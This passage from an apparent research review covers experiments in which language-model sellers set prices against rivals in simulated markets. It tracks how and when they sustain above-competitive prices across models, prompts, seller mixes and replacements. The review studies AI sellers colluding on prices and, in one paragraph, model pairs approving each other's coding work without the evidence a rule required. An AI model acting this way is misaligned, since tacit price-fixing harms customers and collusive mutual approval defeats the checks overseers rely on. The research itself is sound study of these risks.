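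Sellers also charged less when high prices stopped paying off. Garra subtracted a penalty from the profits shown to sellers, without telling them about it. The penalty grew with the size and duration of overpricing. The average P1 price fell to 1.51, close to the competitive level. A search of the sellers' plans found no clear sign that any of them suspected a regulator. The sellers were evidently using their profit records, so a habit of naming high prices can't fully explain what they charged.

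The Keystone runs were by far the longest, and they are the ones that ended at the competitive price. For o3-mini, run length probably made the difference between a high price and a competitive one. It is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek, whose prices had mostly stopped moving halfway through a 300-period run. Whether length mattered for GPT-5.2 is unclear, because Bagaria and colleagues changed the model and the length at the same time. Publishing their prices at period 300, or running GPT-5.2 for 3,000 periods, would do much to separate the two effects.

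The Keystone and DeepSeek sellers had the same memory as the GPT-4 sellers, a record of 100 periods and two written files, so memory cannot explain their lower prices. It could have affected prices in other tests. Fish and colleagues present their tests of newer models together with tests of newer memory designs, and Neves and Bussmann's sellers saw only 20 rounds in detail. No study in the table varied memory in a duopoly while keeping the model the same.

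**The monopoly test.** The single-seller test that Fish and colleagues used to choose GPT-4 might select models that are also good at finding high prices in a duopoly. The Keystone results do not support this. In their single-seller runs, o3-mini found the most profitable price every time, usually within 50 periods, and then priced competitively against a rival. GPT-4o succeeded only 33 percent of the time. (Eight runs cannot produce exactly 33 percent, so it is unclear how many runs that figure comes from.)

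Passing the test therefore doesn't predict high prices, but it makes incompetence a less likely reason for them. Neves and Bussmann report no such test for Sabiá-3, and its seller at 8.90 was losing money. The test will exclude fewer models over time. *EconEvals* includes a harder single-seller task in which demand keeps changing, and scores on its most difficult version rose by about 18 points out of 100 per year for models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

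When the prompt, memory and market are the same, the main remaining difference between the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 experiments is the model. Tran and Yu's results also suggest that the model matters, since gpt-oss-120b priced near the competitive level with the same prompt that led some GPT-5.2 pairs to near-monopoly profits. Why some models set higher prices is unknown. General capability does not explain it, at least not in the simple way that Bagaria and colleagues propose, because GPT-5.2 is the most capable model in the table and its prices were among the highest.

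### Which models remain untested

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these repetitions, and its 21 runs used only P1. It is not known whether the P2 wording would lower its prices, as it did for GPT-4 and DeepSeek. Researchers have also tested GPT-6-Luna, but mainly to find out how quickly high prices form and whether they last.

The studies in the table tested other companies' models less. None of the larger sets of two-seller runs used a Claude model, and the only Gemini model in the table is 2.0 Flash, with a few runs in a different market. *EconEvals* compares models from more companies, but only with its small version of the experiment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released new leading models since the GPT-5.2 runs, and none of the studies in the table includes them. Results differ so much between models given the same prompt that the older results are a poor basis for predicting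 what the new models would charge.

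## Markets in which the sellers differ or there are more of them

In the main GPT-4 experiment, both firms used the same model with the same instructions. Two copies of one model tend to start at similar prices and process the market record in the same way, so each is an unusually predictable rival. They also tend to end at similar prices, which splits the profit about evenly. Real competitors may buy their software from different companies, give it different goals and supply it with different data.

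Lee gives reasons why pairing different models could either lower or raise prices. Sellers that can't communicate have to find a common price and predict how the other will respond to a price cut, and both are harder if the rival follows a different rule. But if one model tends to hold a high price and the other tends to follow it, a mixed market could end up with higher prices than either model reaches against its own copies.

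Sellers that differ may also share the profit unequally. If one firm in the standard market charges 1.80 and the other 1.70, the first earns 27.2 and the second 35.5 under the demand formula. Both earn more than the competitive profit of 22.3, but the firm with the lower price gains far more.

In 21 runs, Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 seller the P1 prompt and the other the P2 prompt. Both sellers' prices stayed above the competitive level. The P1 seller charged more than the P2 seller but earned less. Because the two sellers shared a model and most of their instructions, these runs provide little evidence about firms that use software from different companies.

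### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, made two sellers differ in one respect at a time. They started from a theoretical model with linear demand, in which both firms follow a grim-trigger strategy and can charge only a high price or the competitive one. The high price lasts only if each firm's discount factor reaches the usual threshold, so one impatient firm is enough to end it.

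In an extended version, the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ. Let C be a firm's profit per period when both charge the high price, N its profit when both compete, and D its profit in a period when it alone cuts. The condition for each firm is then

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ · (C − N)).

A firm has to be more patient to resist cutting its price when its rival is less likely to notice the cut. With the profits of the standard logit market, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.39 to 0.56 if the rival notices only half of the cuts.

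Keppo and colleagues returned to the standard logit market and hid the demand formula from the sellers. They used an open DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt stated a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each pairing ten times, then repeated the main pairings five times each with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI.

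The table shows the average price, with its distance from the competitive price in brackets. The profit columns show the profits that the demand formula gives if both firms charge the average price.

| Pair | DeepSeek price | Profit per firm | GPT-5-mini price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 32.7 | 2.31 (+57%) | 23.9 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 27.9 | 2.00 (+36%) | 33.3 |
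| Both patient, one cannot see rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 26.4 | 2.09 (+42%) | 31.8 |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 (+21%) | 32.2 | not tested | |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0%) | 22.3 | 1.05 (−29%) | 2.3 |

With the DeepSeek model, differences in patience and data both lowered prices, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a seller with a discount factor of 0 would end high prices altogether, but the price stayed about halfway between those of the two matched pairs. One would expect such a price from replacing a patient seller with a short-sighted one, even if the difference between them had no effect of its own. The lower price in the data test could also come from less data rather than unequal data, because Keppo and colleagues did not run a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices.

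A patient seller can also keep the price above the competitive level without any threat, through what economists call price leadership. If its rival always chooses the best reply for current profit, then by the demand formula the patient seller does best at about 1.64, and the rival's best reply is about 1.55. The patient seller earns 23.7 and the rival 29.5, both more than under competition. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65, very close to the leader's best price, and the short-sighted one charged 1.60. By the formula, the patient seller earned 26.4 and the short-sighted one 29.8.

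The better-informed seller also gained in the data experiment. In the run described in detail, the seller without its rival's prices held its price at 1.60. The other seller first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55, earning a profit of 27.7 against its rival's 24.8. This fits the extended model, in which the firm whose price cuts are hard to detect is more tempted to cut.

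Model size had little effect on the price, although the unequal pair took 458 periods to meet the stopping rule instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that anchors the price and the smaller one as its follower. Their own example fits this description poorly, because the smaller model charged more on average over the first 344 periods (1.89 against 1.82) and again at the end (1.80 against 1.75). The larger model earned the extra profit, but the smaller one was the leader if leading means holding the higher price.

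The GPT-5-mini check produced a larger price increase. Its patient sellers charged 2.31, which is so far above the joint-monopoly level that each firm earned barely more than under competition. When one seller was short-sighted, the price fell to 2.00 and profits rose almost to the monopoly level. Keppo and colleagues interpret the lower price as weaker collusion, but in this case the difference between the sellers helped the firms.

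Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, which casts doubt on whether the patience setting worked as intended. A seller that maximises current profit should charge 1.47 in this market, so these sellers gave up about nine tenths of the competitive profit. The discount factor of 0 may have prompted the model to price low. An instruction to avoid collusion had much the same effect on two patient sellers, which charged about 1.04.

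Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek seller with an already trained Q-learning seller. No pair met the stopping rule within 1,000 periods, and they conclude from this that mixing the two kinds of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely. But prices stayed slightly above the competitive level. The lower of the two prices in the final period averaged 1.51 when the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 1.58 when it kept learning, so the average of both prices must have been at least as high.

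### More than two sellers

Economists expect high prices to be harder to sustain with more firms, because a firm that cuts its price can take customers from more rivals and has a smaller share of the joint profit. In the standard logit market, the discount factor needed to deter a cut from the joint-monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five. Calvano and colleagues found that their Q-learning sellers also sustained high prices less well as the number of sellers grew.

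Keppo and colleagues ran their patient DeepSeek sellers in markets of two to five sellers. They measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so their figures understate how far prices were above the competitive level in the larger markets. The table adds the benchmarks for each market size, calculated from the demand formula.

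| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Observed price | Published increase | Increase over own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers did better than two and averaged exactly the joint-monopoly price of 2.00. That may be partly luck, since 2.00 is also an obvious round number, and one seller justified it by noting that its competitors charged the same. Prices were lower with four and five sellers, but even with five they stayed clearly above the competitive level. The five-seller figure of 1.51 is again the lowest price in the final period, so the average was probably higher.

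Keppo and colleagues' results support the conclusion that the price is further below the monopoly level with four or five sellers than with two or three. They also conclude that collusion fails with five sellers, on the grounds that no five-seller run met the stopping rule. The results do not support this stronger conclusion, because the rule requires every price to be within 5 percent of every other, which is harder to satisfy with five prices than with two.

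### Models from four companies

Lee tested models from different companies against one another. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 periods. The sellers used inexpensive models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Their prompt was a shortened form of P1. It showed them all four prices for the last 20 periods and let them write a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each.

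Lee ran 11 kinds of market 20 times each: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models. The results come from the last 50 periods. The competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. The second column of figures gives the Δ the mixed markets would have if it were the average of the Δ in the single-model markets.

| Market | Δ | Average of single-model markets | Price | Runs that settled |
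|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
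| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The negative Δ in the GPT-only market came from overpricing rather than competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, the sellers drifted to prices between about 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing. Prices in four of the Gemini-only runs similarly stayed at 3.00, which left each firm with less than half the competitive profit. Claude's presence seems to have helped Gemini avoid this, because only one of the Gemini and Claude runs ended far above the monopoly price.

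#### Who holds the price up

Lee attributes the high prices in several mixed markets to Gemini, which opened at 3.00 in every run. Claude always opened at 2.50, the middle of the range from 0 to 5 that the prompt allowed. Nobody has tested whether a different range would change the opening prices and, as a result, the final prices.

Prices then fell for about 30 periods. After that, Gemini changed its price in only 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent, so prices stayed roughly where they were. According to Lee, markets with Gemini settle higher because Gemini starts and ends its descent at higher prices than the other models. The opening price can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude, and still ended much lower in markets of its own.

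Gemini and Claude sellers rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. When a rival newly undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time. These undercuts arose during play, so they are weaker evidence than forced cuts would be. Still, they suggest that prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped adjusting, which is not tacit collusion in the strict sense.

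GPT had the opposite effect on stability. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of 120 without one. GPT kept moving its price slightly toward its rivals' prices, and they responded. This may also explain why the market with all four models came closest to the competitive price. Lee attributes that result to the three rivals' lower average opening prices, which pull a single Gemini seller down. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

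#### Who gains from it

In each two-model market, the model with the lower average price earned more.

| Cheaper model | Other model | Prices | Δ of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Gemini | 2.07 and 2.09 | 0.95 and 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 1.79 and 1.85 | 0.87 and 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | Claude | 1.53 and 1.59 | 0.39 and 0.27 |
| Gemini | GPT | 2.05 and 2.07 | 0.52 and 0.17 |
| Claude | GPT | 1.50 and 1.60 | 0.25 and −0.32 |
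| DeepSeek | GPT | 1.47 and 1.63 | 0.26 and −0.48 |

The pattern is clearest in the market with Gemini and DeepSeek sellers. DeepSeek sellers priced six cents below Gemini and earned far more than in markets with only DeepSeek sellers, where Δ was 0.24. Gemini did not close the gap. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which the leader gives up sales to its followers to keep the price high.

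Claude and Gemini earned the same in 14 of 20 runs, so the gap between their average profits comes from only six runs. Lee also reports that the ranking of DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT by profit holds when all four compete, but in that market Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek (0.16 against 0.12). GPT had the lowest average price there but still earned the least, because its price kept moving at the wrong times.

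The effect of mixing models on total profit is less certain. Across all runs, Δ averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed markets differs reliably from its single-model average after correcting for seven comparisons. The drop in the market with all four models is the most credible of the seven differences, because it is reliable on a second test and was almost the same in two separate batches of runs.

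### Differences in memory and data

Two firms can also use the same model but connect it to their markets differently. *How language model agents reshape price competition* examines this in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Competitive prices are about 0.13 or below, and the monopoly price is 0.36, the highest price permitted.

One seller, modelled on those of Fish and colleagues, saw the full record of recent periods and named one price. In two of the runs, its rival saw only a summary of past periods and gave a set of probabilities, from which a program drew its price. Both sellers used Gemini 3 Flash. When they could see each other's prices, the full-record seller charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival charged the same price in two thirds of those periods and one step less in the rest, which earned it 66 percent of the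 profit.

In the second run, the rival could no longer see the full-record seller's prices. The average price in the last 100 periods fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The rival learned from its own sales that high prices worked, and it took 71 percent of the profit. In this pattern, which the paper calls "anchor-and-harvest", one seller keeps returning to a high price and the other sells just below it. The high-priced seller sometimes drops its price briefly to win back customers.

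Which seller benefits is hard to predict. In another pair, both sellers named single prices, but one had the full record and the other had a summary. The summary seller earned 86 percent of the profit when both could see their rival's prices, but the full-record seller earned 75 percent when the summary seller could not see its rival's prices. With GPT-5.6 Terra instead of Gemini, and all prices visible, the two sellers split the profit equally at the highest price. When the model was allowed to reason at a medium level, the full-record seller earned 96 percent.

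Prices fell to about the competitive level when three sellers of two kinds competed. In markets with only full-record sellers, prices stayed above that level, and the profit share was 0.26 with three sellers and 0.36 with four. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so the profit shares and the effect of adding a seller could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

Runs in the standard logit market help answer the question about data that Keppo and colleagues left open. Both sellers had the same set-up, and the experimenters ran each version five times. Hiding the rival's price from both sellers roughly halved the price increase, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Less information can therefore lower prices even when both sellers have the same information.

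### Firms that choose their set-up

All of these experiments fix in advance which seller each firm uses. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, ask which sellers firms would pick if they cared only about profit. They used GPT-5-mini with prompts similar to those of Fish and colleagues, and varied a hint about strategy and a record of earlier play that the seller could read before the market opened. Six such set-ups then competed in pairs for 50 periods, with only four permitted prices between about 1.25 and the joint-monopoly price.

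Two of the six set-ups were equilibrium choices, meaning that if both firms use one of them, neither gains by switching to another. One gave the seller a record of play against tit-for-tat (a rule that copies the rival's last move) and a hint to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other gave the seller a record of play against a trained Q-learning seller and no hint. Sellers with either set-up earned close to the monopoly profit against sellers with the same set-up and against sellers with the other, so high prices did not require identical sellers.

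Most other pairings did worse. Against a rival drawn at random from the six set-ups, the best set-up achieved a Δ of about 0.37, the second best about 0.26, and the other four between 0.11 and 0.15. The top two had an advantage because Luo and colleagues had given them records of play against partners chosen for their ability to sustain high prices. A firm that deliberately supplies such records is doing more than asking the model to make a profit.

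A seller with no record and no hint usually charged the competitive price. Luo and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the GPT-4 result, and that they had to use newer models because the old ones were no longer available. Yet the patient GPT-5-mini sellers of Keppo and colleagues charged 2.31. The two experiments differ in the permitted prices, the length of the runs and the wording of the goal, and it is unclear which difference explains why the same model produced such different results.

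Unequal costs may be a bigger obstacle to high prices than different software. When Luo and colleagues let firms choose among Q-learning sellers and gave one firm a unit cost of 0.8 instead of 1, the low-cost firm did best with a competitive set-up, and high prices largely disappeared. They did not test unequal costs with language models.

### Lower prices, or high prices shared unequally?

The main evidence that high prices vanish when sellers differ comes from the most varied markets. Half of Lee's runs with all four models ended near the competitive price, as did the three-seller markets that mixed two set-ups. In Luo and colleagues' random pairings, sellers captured only a small part of the possible gain. Keppo and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted pricing software. But the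 difference between a station with pricing software and one without it is more basic than the difference between a Claude seller and a Gemini seller.

Markets with two kinds of seller mostly support the other reading. Prices stayed above the competitive level when GPT-4 sellers had different prompts, when DeepSeek sellers differed in patience, data or size, and in every two-seller market where the sellers had different set-ups but sold identical products. In Lee's experiments, markets that mixed Gemini and Claude sellers came closer to the monopoly profit than markets with only one of the two models. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

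More evidence supports this second reading, at least for markets with only two kinds of seller. Differences between sellers do not reliably bring prices down to the competitive level, and the cheaper seller usually earns more. The final price depends mostly on which models and set-ups compete with each other.

An unequal split could still undermine high prices over time, because the firm that holds the price up earns less than the others and so has a reason to change its software. In Lee's market of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Δ was 0.59 for the Gemini firms and 0.87 for the DeepSeek firms, so a Gemini firm might want to switch. But if every firm used DeepSeek, Δ would fall to 0.24 for all of them. Lee did not run a market with one Gemini seller and three DeepSeek sellers, which would show whether a single firm gains by switching.

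## How quickly high prices form, and whether they survive a new rival

A firm that replaces its pricing software puts a new seller into a market whose prices may have settled long ago. The effect on prices depends partly on how sellers reach a high price. They could start near the competitive price and raise it together, or start above it and stop cutting before they get there. A seller that raises its price from the competitive level of 1.47 has to risk charging more than its rival, but a high price on the way down may only mean that the sellers have not finished cutting.

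### Down from above

Fish and colleagues report their GPT-4 sellers' prices as averages over periods 251 to 300, which don't show how prices reached their final level. But they also print the record of one market's first nine periods in an example prompt. The instruction in that prompt differs from both P1 and P2. It invites risky experiments, as P2 does, and also tells the seller to watch the competitor's pricing and respond in the most profitable way. The last column is calculated from the demand formula because a seller never sees its rival's profit.

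| Period | Seller's price | Rival's price | Units the seller sold | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.19 | 21.19 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.78 | 48.60 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 | 39.2 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 | 36.2 |
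| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 | 32.66 |

In each of the first seven periods, the lower-priced firm earned more, and in all but one of them the higher-priced firm then cut its price. The average of the two prices fell from 2.63 in period 1 to 1.80 in period 9, so the pair came down to a shared high price. One firm opened at 1.50, close to the competitive price, but the two were never near that price at the same time.

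They also cut prices past the most profitable point. In period 7 their combined profit was 67.4, just short of the 67.5 a monopolist would earn, but both kept cutting, and prices were still falling when the record ended. Continuing to cut by five cents per period would have brought them to the competitive price around period 16. The P1 and P2 pairs were still well above that price more than 200 periods later, so if those pairs started similarly, their price cuts must have slowed or stopped.

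This is one market with an unusual instruction, but some of the published P1 and P2 plans suggest that prices moved in the same direction. In period 23, one P1 seller planned to stay between $21 and $22 in a market where the joint-monopoly price is $19.25. At the same scale, a P2 plan from period 17 gave $19 to $21 as the best range. Later P2 plans mention $16.00 to $16.50 (period 191) and $14.20 to $14.90 (period 271), the second of which is about the competitive level. These plans are only weak evidence of a trend because they may come from different runs and Fish and colleagues chose the excerpts to illustrate topics.

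Prices mostly fell in later experiments too. In Lee's four-seller markets they fell for about 30 periods, and Bagaria and colleagues' GPT-4o and o3-mini sellers also gradually lowered their prices. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, a patient DeepSeek seller opened at 5.00 and then moved between 2.50 and 2.00, while its rival stayed between 1.80 and 2.00. From about period 76, both charged close to 1.79.

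Prices can also rise from a low start. In Han, Wu and Xiao's experiment, firms began at cost and still ended well above the competitive price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* describes a faster rise, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The language-model seller's rival was a simple rule that raised its price one step after a period with sales and lowered it one step after a period without. From period 3 the language-model seller charged the same price as the rule, so the two split the customers. Because the rule now made sales every period, it kept raising its price, and both prices reached the highest permitted level in period 21 and stayed there. This is a single run, and it was the rule that kept raising the price.

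### A pilot with GPT-6-Luna

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how soon high prices form and how a new seller affects them, using a small pilot reported in its appendix. The pilot ran five markets for 30 periods each, with the standard logit demand, the P1 prompt and the two written files. GPT-6-Luna set the prices for both firms.

Cahyono defined a band of high prices from about 1.70, halfway between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, to about 2.32, 20 percent above the joint-monopoly price. High prices counted as formed in the second period in which both firms priced inside the band. Three markets met this condition, in periods 13, 21 and 23. The other two failed because their prices, which stayed above the joint-monopoly price, were too high for the band.

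The two periods need not be consecutive, so a pair can qualify while its prices are falling through the band. Under this rule, the GPT-4 pair in the table above would count as having formed high prices by period 6, even though its prices were still changing a lot.

Cahyono then continued each of the three successful markets for ten periods in three versions, giving 30 periods per version. Both sellers were inside the band in all 30 periods when neither was replaced, in 9 when a fresh copy of the model replaced one seller, and in 1 when fresh copies replaced both.

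Prices did not become competitive in the remaining periods. The new sellers opened above the monopoly price, near the ceiling stated in their prompt, so replacing sellers ended the pattern by raising prices. Q-learning sellers' prices instead fell most of the way to the competitive level when they faced unfamiliar partners.

A newcomer that keeps its price near the ceiling soon loses almost all its sales. By the demand formula, a firm that charges 4.00 against a rival at 1.925 sells about a hundredth of a unit, while the rival's profit rises from 33.75 to about 53. The remaining seller then has little reason to start a price war. Its most profitable price is about 1.80, the same as if it were alone in the market.

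The continuations were too short to show whether high prices would form again, because the original pairs had needed at least 13 periods and the new pairs had only ten. When Cahyono replaced both sellers, the market was in effect starting over. High prices appeared in 1 of the 30 periods that followed, which is unsurprising because none of the three original markets had more than one such period in its first ten.

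The higher count with one seller replaced, 9 periods instead of 1, might mean that the remaining seller helps the newcomer find a shared price sooner. Cahyono found a similar effect in the main experiment, a coding task in which pairs of models approved each other's work although a rule required evidence, which the models had no way to send. With the reward still in place, GPT-6-Luna pairs returned to mutual approval within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs after Cahyono replaced one member, and in 2 of 15 after replacing both. The pricing pilot is too small to confirm this effect for prices, since all nine periods could have come from one market.

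High prices formed in three of five markets, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Cahyono does not consider the pilot a usable test of persistence, because new sellers did not price competitively to begin with. If new pairs normally priced near 1.47, high prices after a replacement would show that the remaining seller had carried them over. But new GPT-6-Luna sellers start at even higher prices than the old ones, so that comparison is not possible.

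### The ceiling and the first price

GPT-6-Luna's new sellers opened close to the ceiling, one of only two amounts of money a seller knows before its first sale. This looks like anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number someone has just seen. GPT-4's opening prices varied more. In the two example prompts that Fish and colleagues print, both with a ceiling of $4.51, one firm is at $1.50 each time, while its rival is at $3.75 in one and $2.76 in the other. But at least one GPT-4 seller seems to have tried a price near the ceiling, because its plan for period 12 includes the advice to "Refrain from setting a price close to $4.51 in the future" on the grounds that profits there had been very low.

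The ceiling probably explains only part of the high first prices. Keppo and colleagues describe a prompt that gives the unit cost and a discount factor but no ceiling, and one of their sellers still opened at 5.00. Some models may simply start with a high price when they have no information about demand.

It is also unclear how much a seller's first price affects its final price. The firm that opened at 3.75 sold almost nothing and charged 1.75 one period later. In the single-model markets of Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers opened higher than Claude sellers but ended lower. The ceiling would matter more if sellers lowered their prices gradually and stopped as soon as their profits looked good, because a higher first price could then lead to a higher final one. Fish and colleagues never varied the ceiling relative to the joint-monopoly price, so their runs cannot show whether it had this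 effect. Running the same market with several ceilings, and once with none, would test this.

### How the speed compares with Q-learning

Fish and colleagues write that their sellers reach high prices quickly, but an average over periods 251 to 300 shows only that prices were high by then. Other teams report more precise counts, though each counts something different.

| Sellers | What the researchers counted | Periods |
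|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-6-Luna sellers | Second period with both prices in the high band | 13, 21 and 23, in 3 of 5 markets |
| A language model and a simple rule | Both at the highest permitted price | 21, in one run |
| Two patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers | Start of 100 periods with prices within 5 percent of each other | About 95 on average, in 10 runs |
| Two Q-learning sellers | End of 100,000 periods without a change in either seller's preferred prices | About 850,000 at middling settings |

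The DeepSeek figure comes from the stopping rule of Keppo and colleagues, which ends a run after 100 periods of agreement. Their runs lasted 195 periods on average, including those final 100.

If a period lasts five minutes, 23 periods take about two hours and 95 take about eight hours, compared with eight years for Q-learning. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Q-learning's stopping rule is much stricter and its profits start to rise long before that rule is met. Even if Q-learning needed only a tenth of the time, it would be several hundred times slower than the DeepSeek sellers.

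Language-model sellers can reach competitive prices just as quickly. Pairs of short-sighted DeepSeek sellers met the same stopping rule after 159 periods, at a competitive price of 1.47, sooner than patient sellers settled on a high price. Convergence can take considerably longer with more sellers; four patient sellers needed 542 periods. *How language model agents reshape price competition* also reports that prices fell rapidly from high opening levels to nearly the lowest ones when sellers worked from summaries and stated price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods. In the same market, standard learning algorithms that see only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive level. The speed seems to come from using a language model, whether prices end up high or competitive.

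### Three meanings of "stable"

A high price can be called stable if it hardly moves late in a run, returns after a disturbance, or lasts for thousands of periods. Researchers have measured late price movement in many runs, but they have checked whether prices return after a disturbance in only a few short tests. No published experiment in the standard market appears to show language-model sellers keeping prices high for thousands of periods.

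Prices often move little late in a run. In the run described by Keppo and colleagues, the two sellers' prices had standard deviations of only 0.011 and 0.005 after settling near 1.79. Meeting the stopping rule is weaker evidence of stability. The rule compares the two firms' prices in the same period, so two sellers that slowly cut their prices together would also meet it. The run then ends, so later prices are not observed.

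There is much less evidence that high prices return after a disturbance. After Tran and Yu forced one-period price cuts, GPT-5.2 rivals were still charging noticeably less than they otherwise would have in the few periods that followed. Q-learning sellers usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods, so a slightly longer test might have shown GPT-5.2 sellers doing the same. Replacing a seller is a much larger disturbance, and Cahyono's ten-period continuations were too short to show whether high prices return after it.

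Most teams have not run their experiments long enough to show whether high prices last for thousands of periods. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only runs of 300 periods. In the 3,000-period runs of Bagaria and colleagues, prices fell to the competitive level or were still falling toward it, but those runs used different language models.

High prices can also last for a few hundred periods and then collapse. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, a language-model seller competed against a learning algorithm called coin betting, which uses the rival's prices to calculate what each alternative price would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two price steps below the seller and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the seller gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19, in a market where the highest permitted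 price is 0.36 and the competitive level is about 0.13. Stopping the run at period 150 would have wrongly suggested that the high price lasts.

The same paper argues that researchers should pay more attention to price patterns that never settle, such as anchor-and-harvest, in which one seller keeps returning to a high price. Such a market fails any test that requires price movements to be small, but customers can pay more than the competitive price while the pattern lasts.

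Time and money are the main obstacles to longer runs. Keppo and colleagues needed 48 to 72 hours for a run of 1,000 periods. At that speed, a run of 10,000 periods would take 20 to 30 days.
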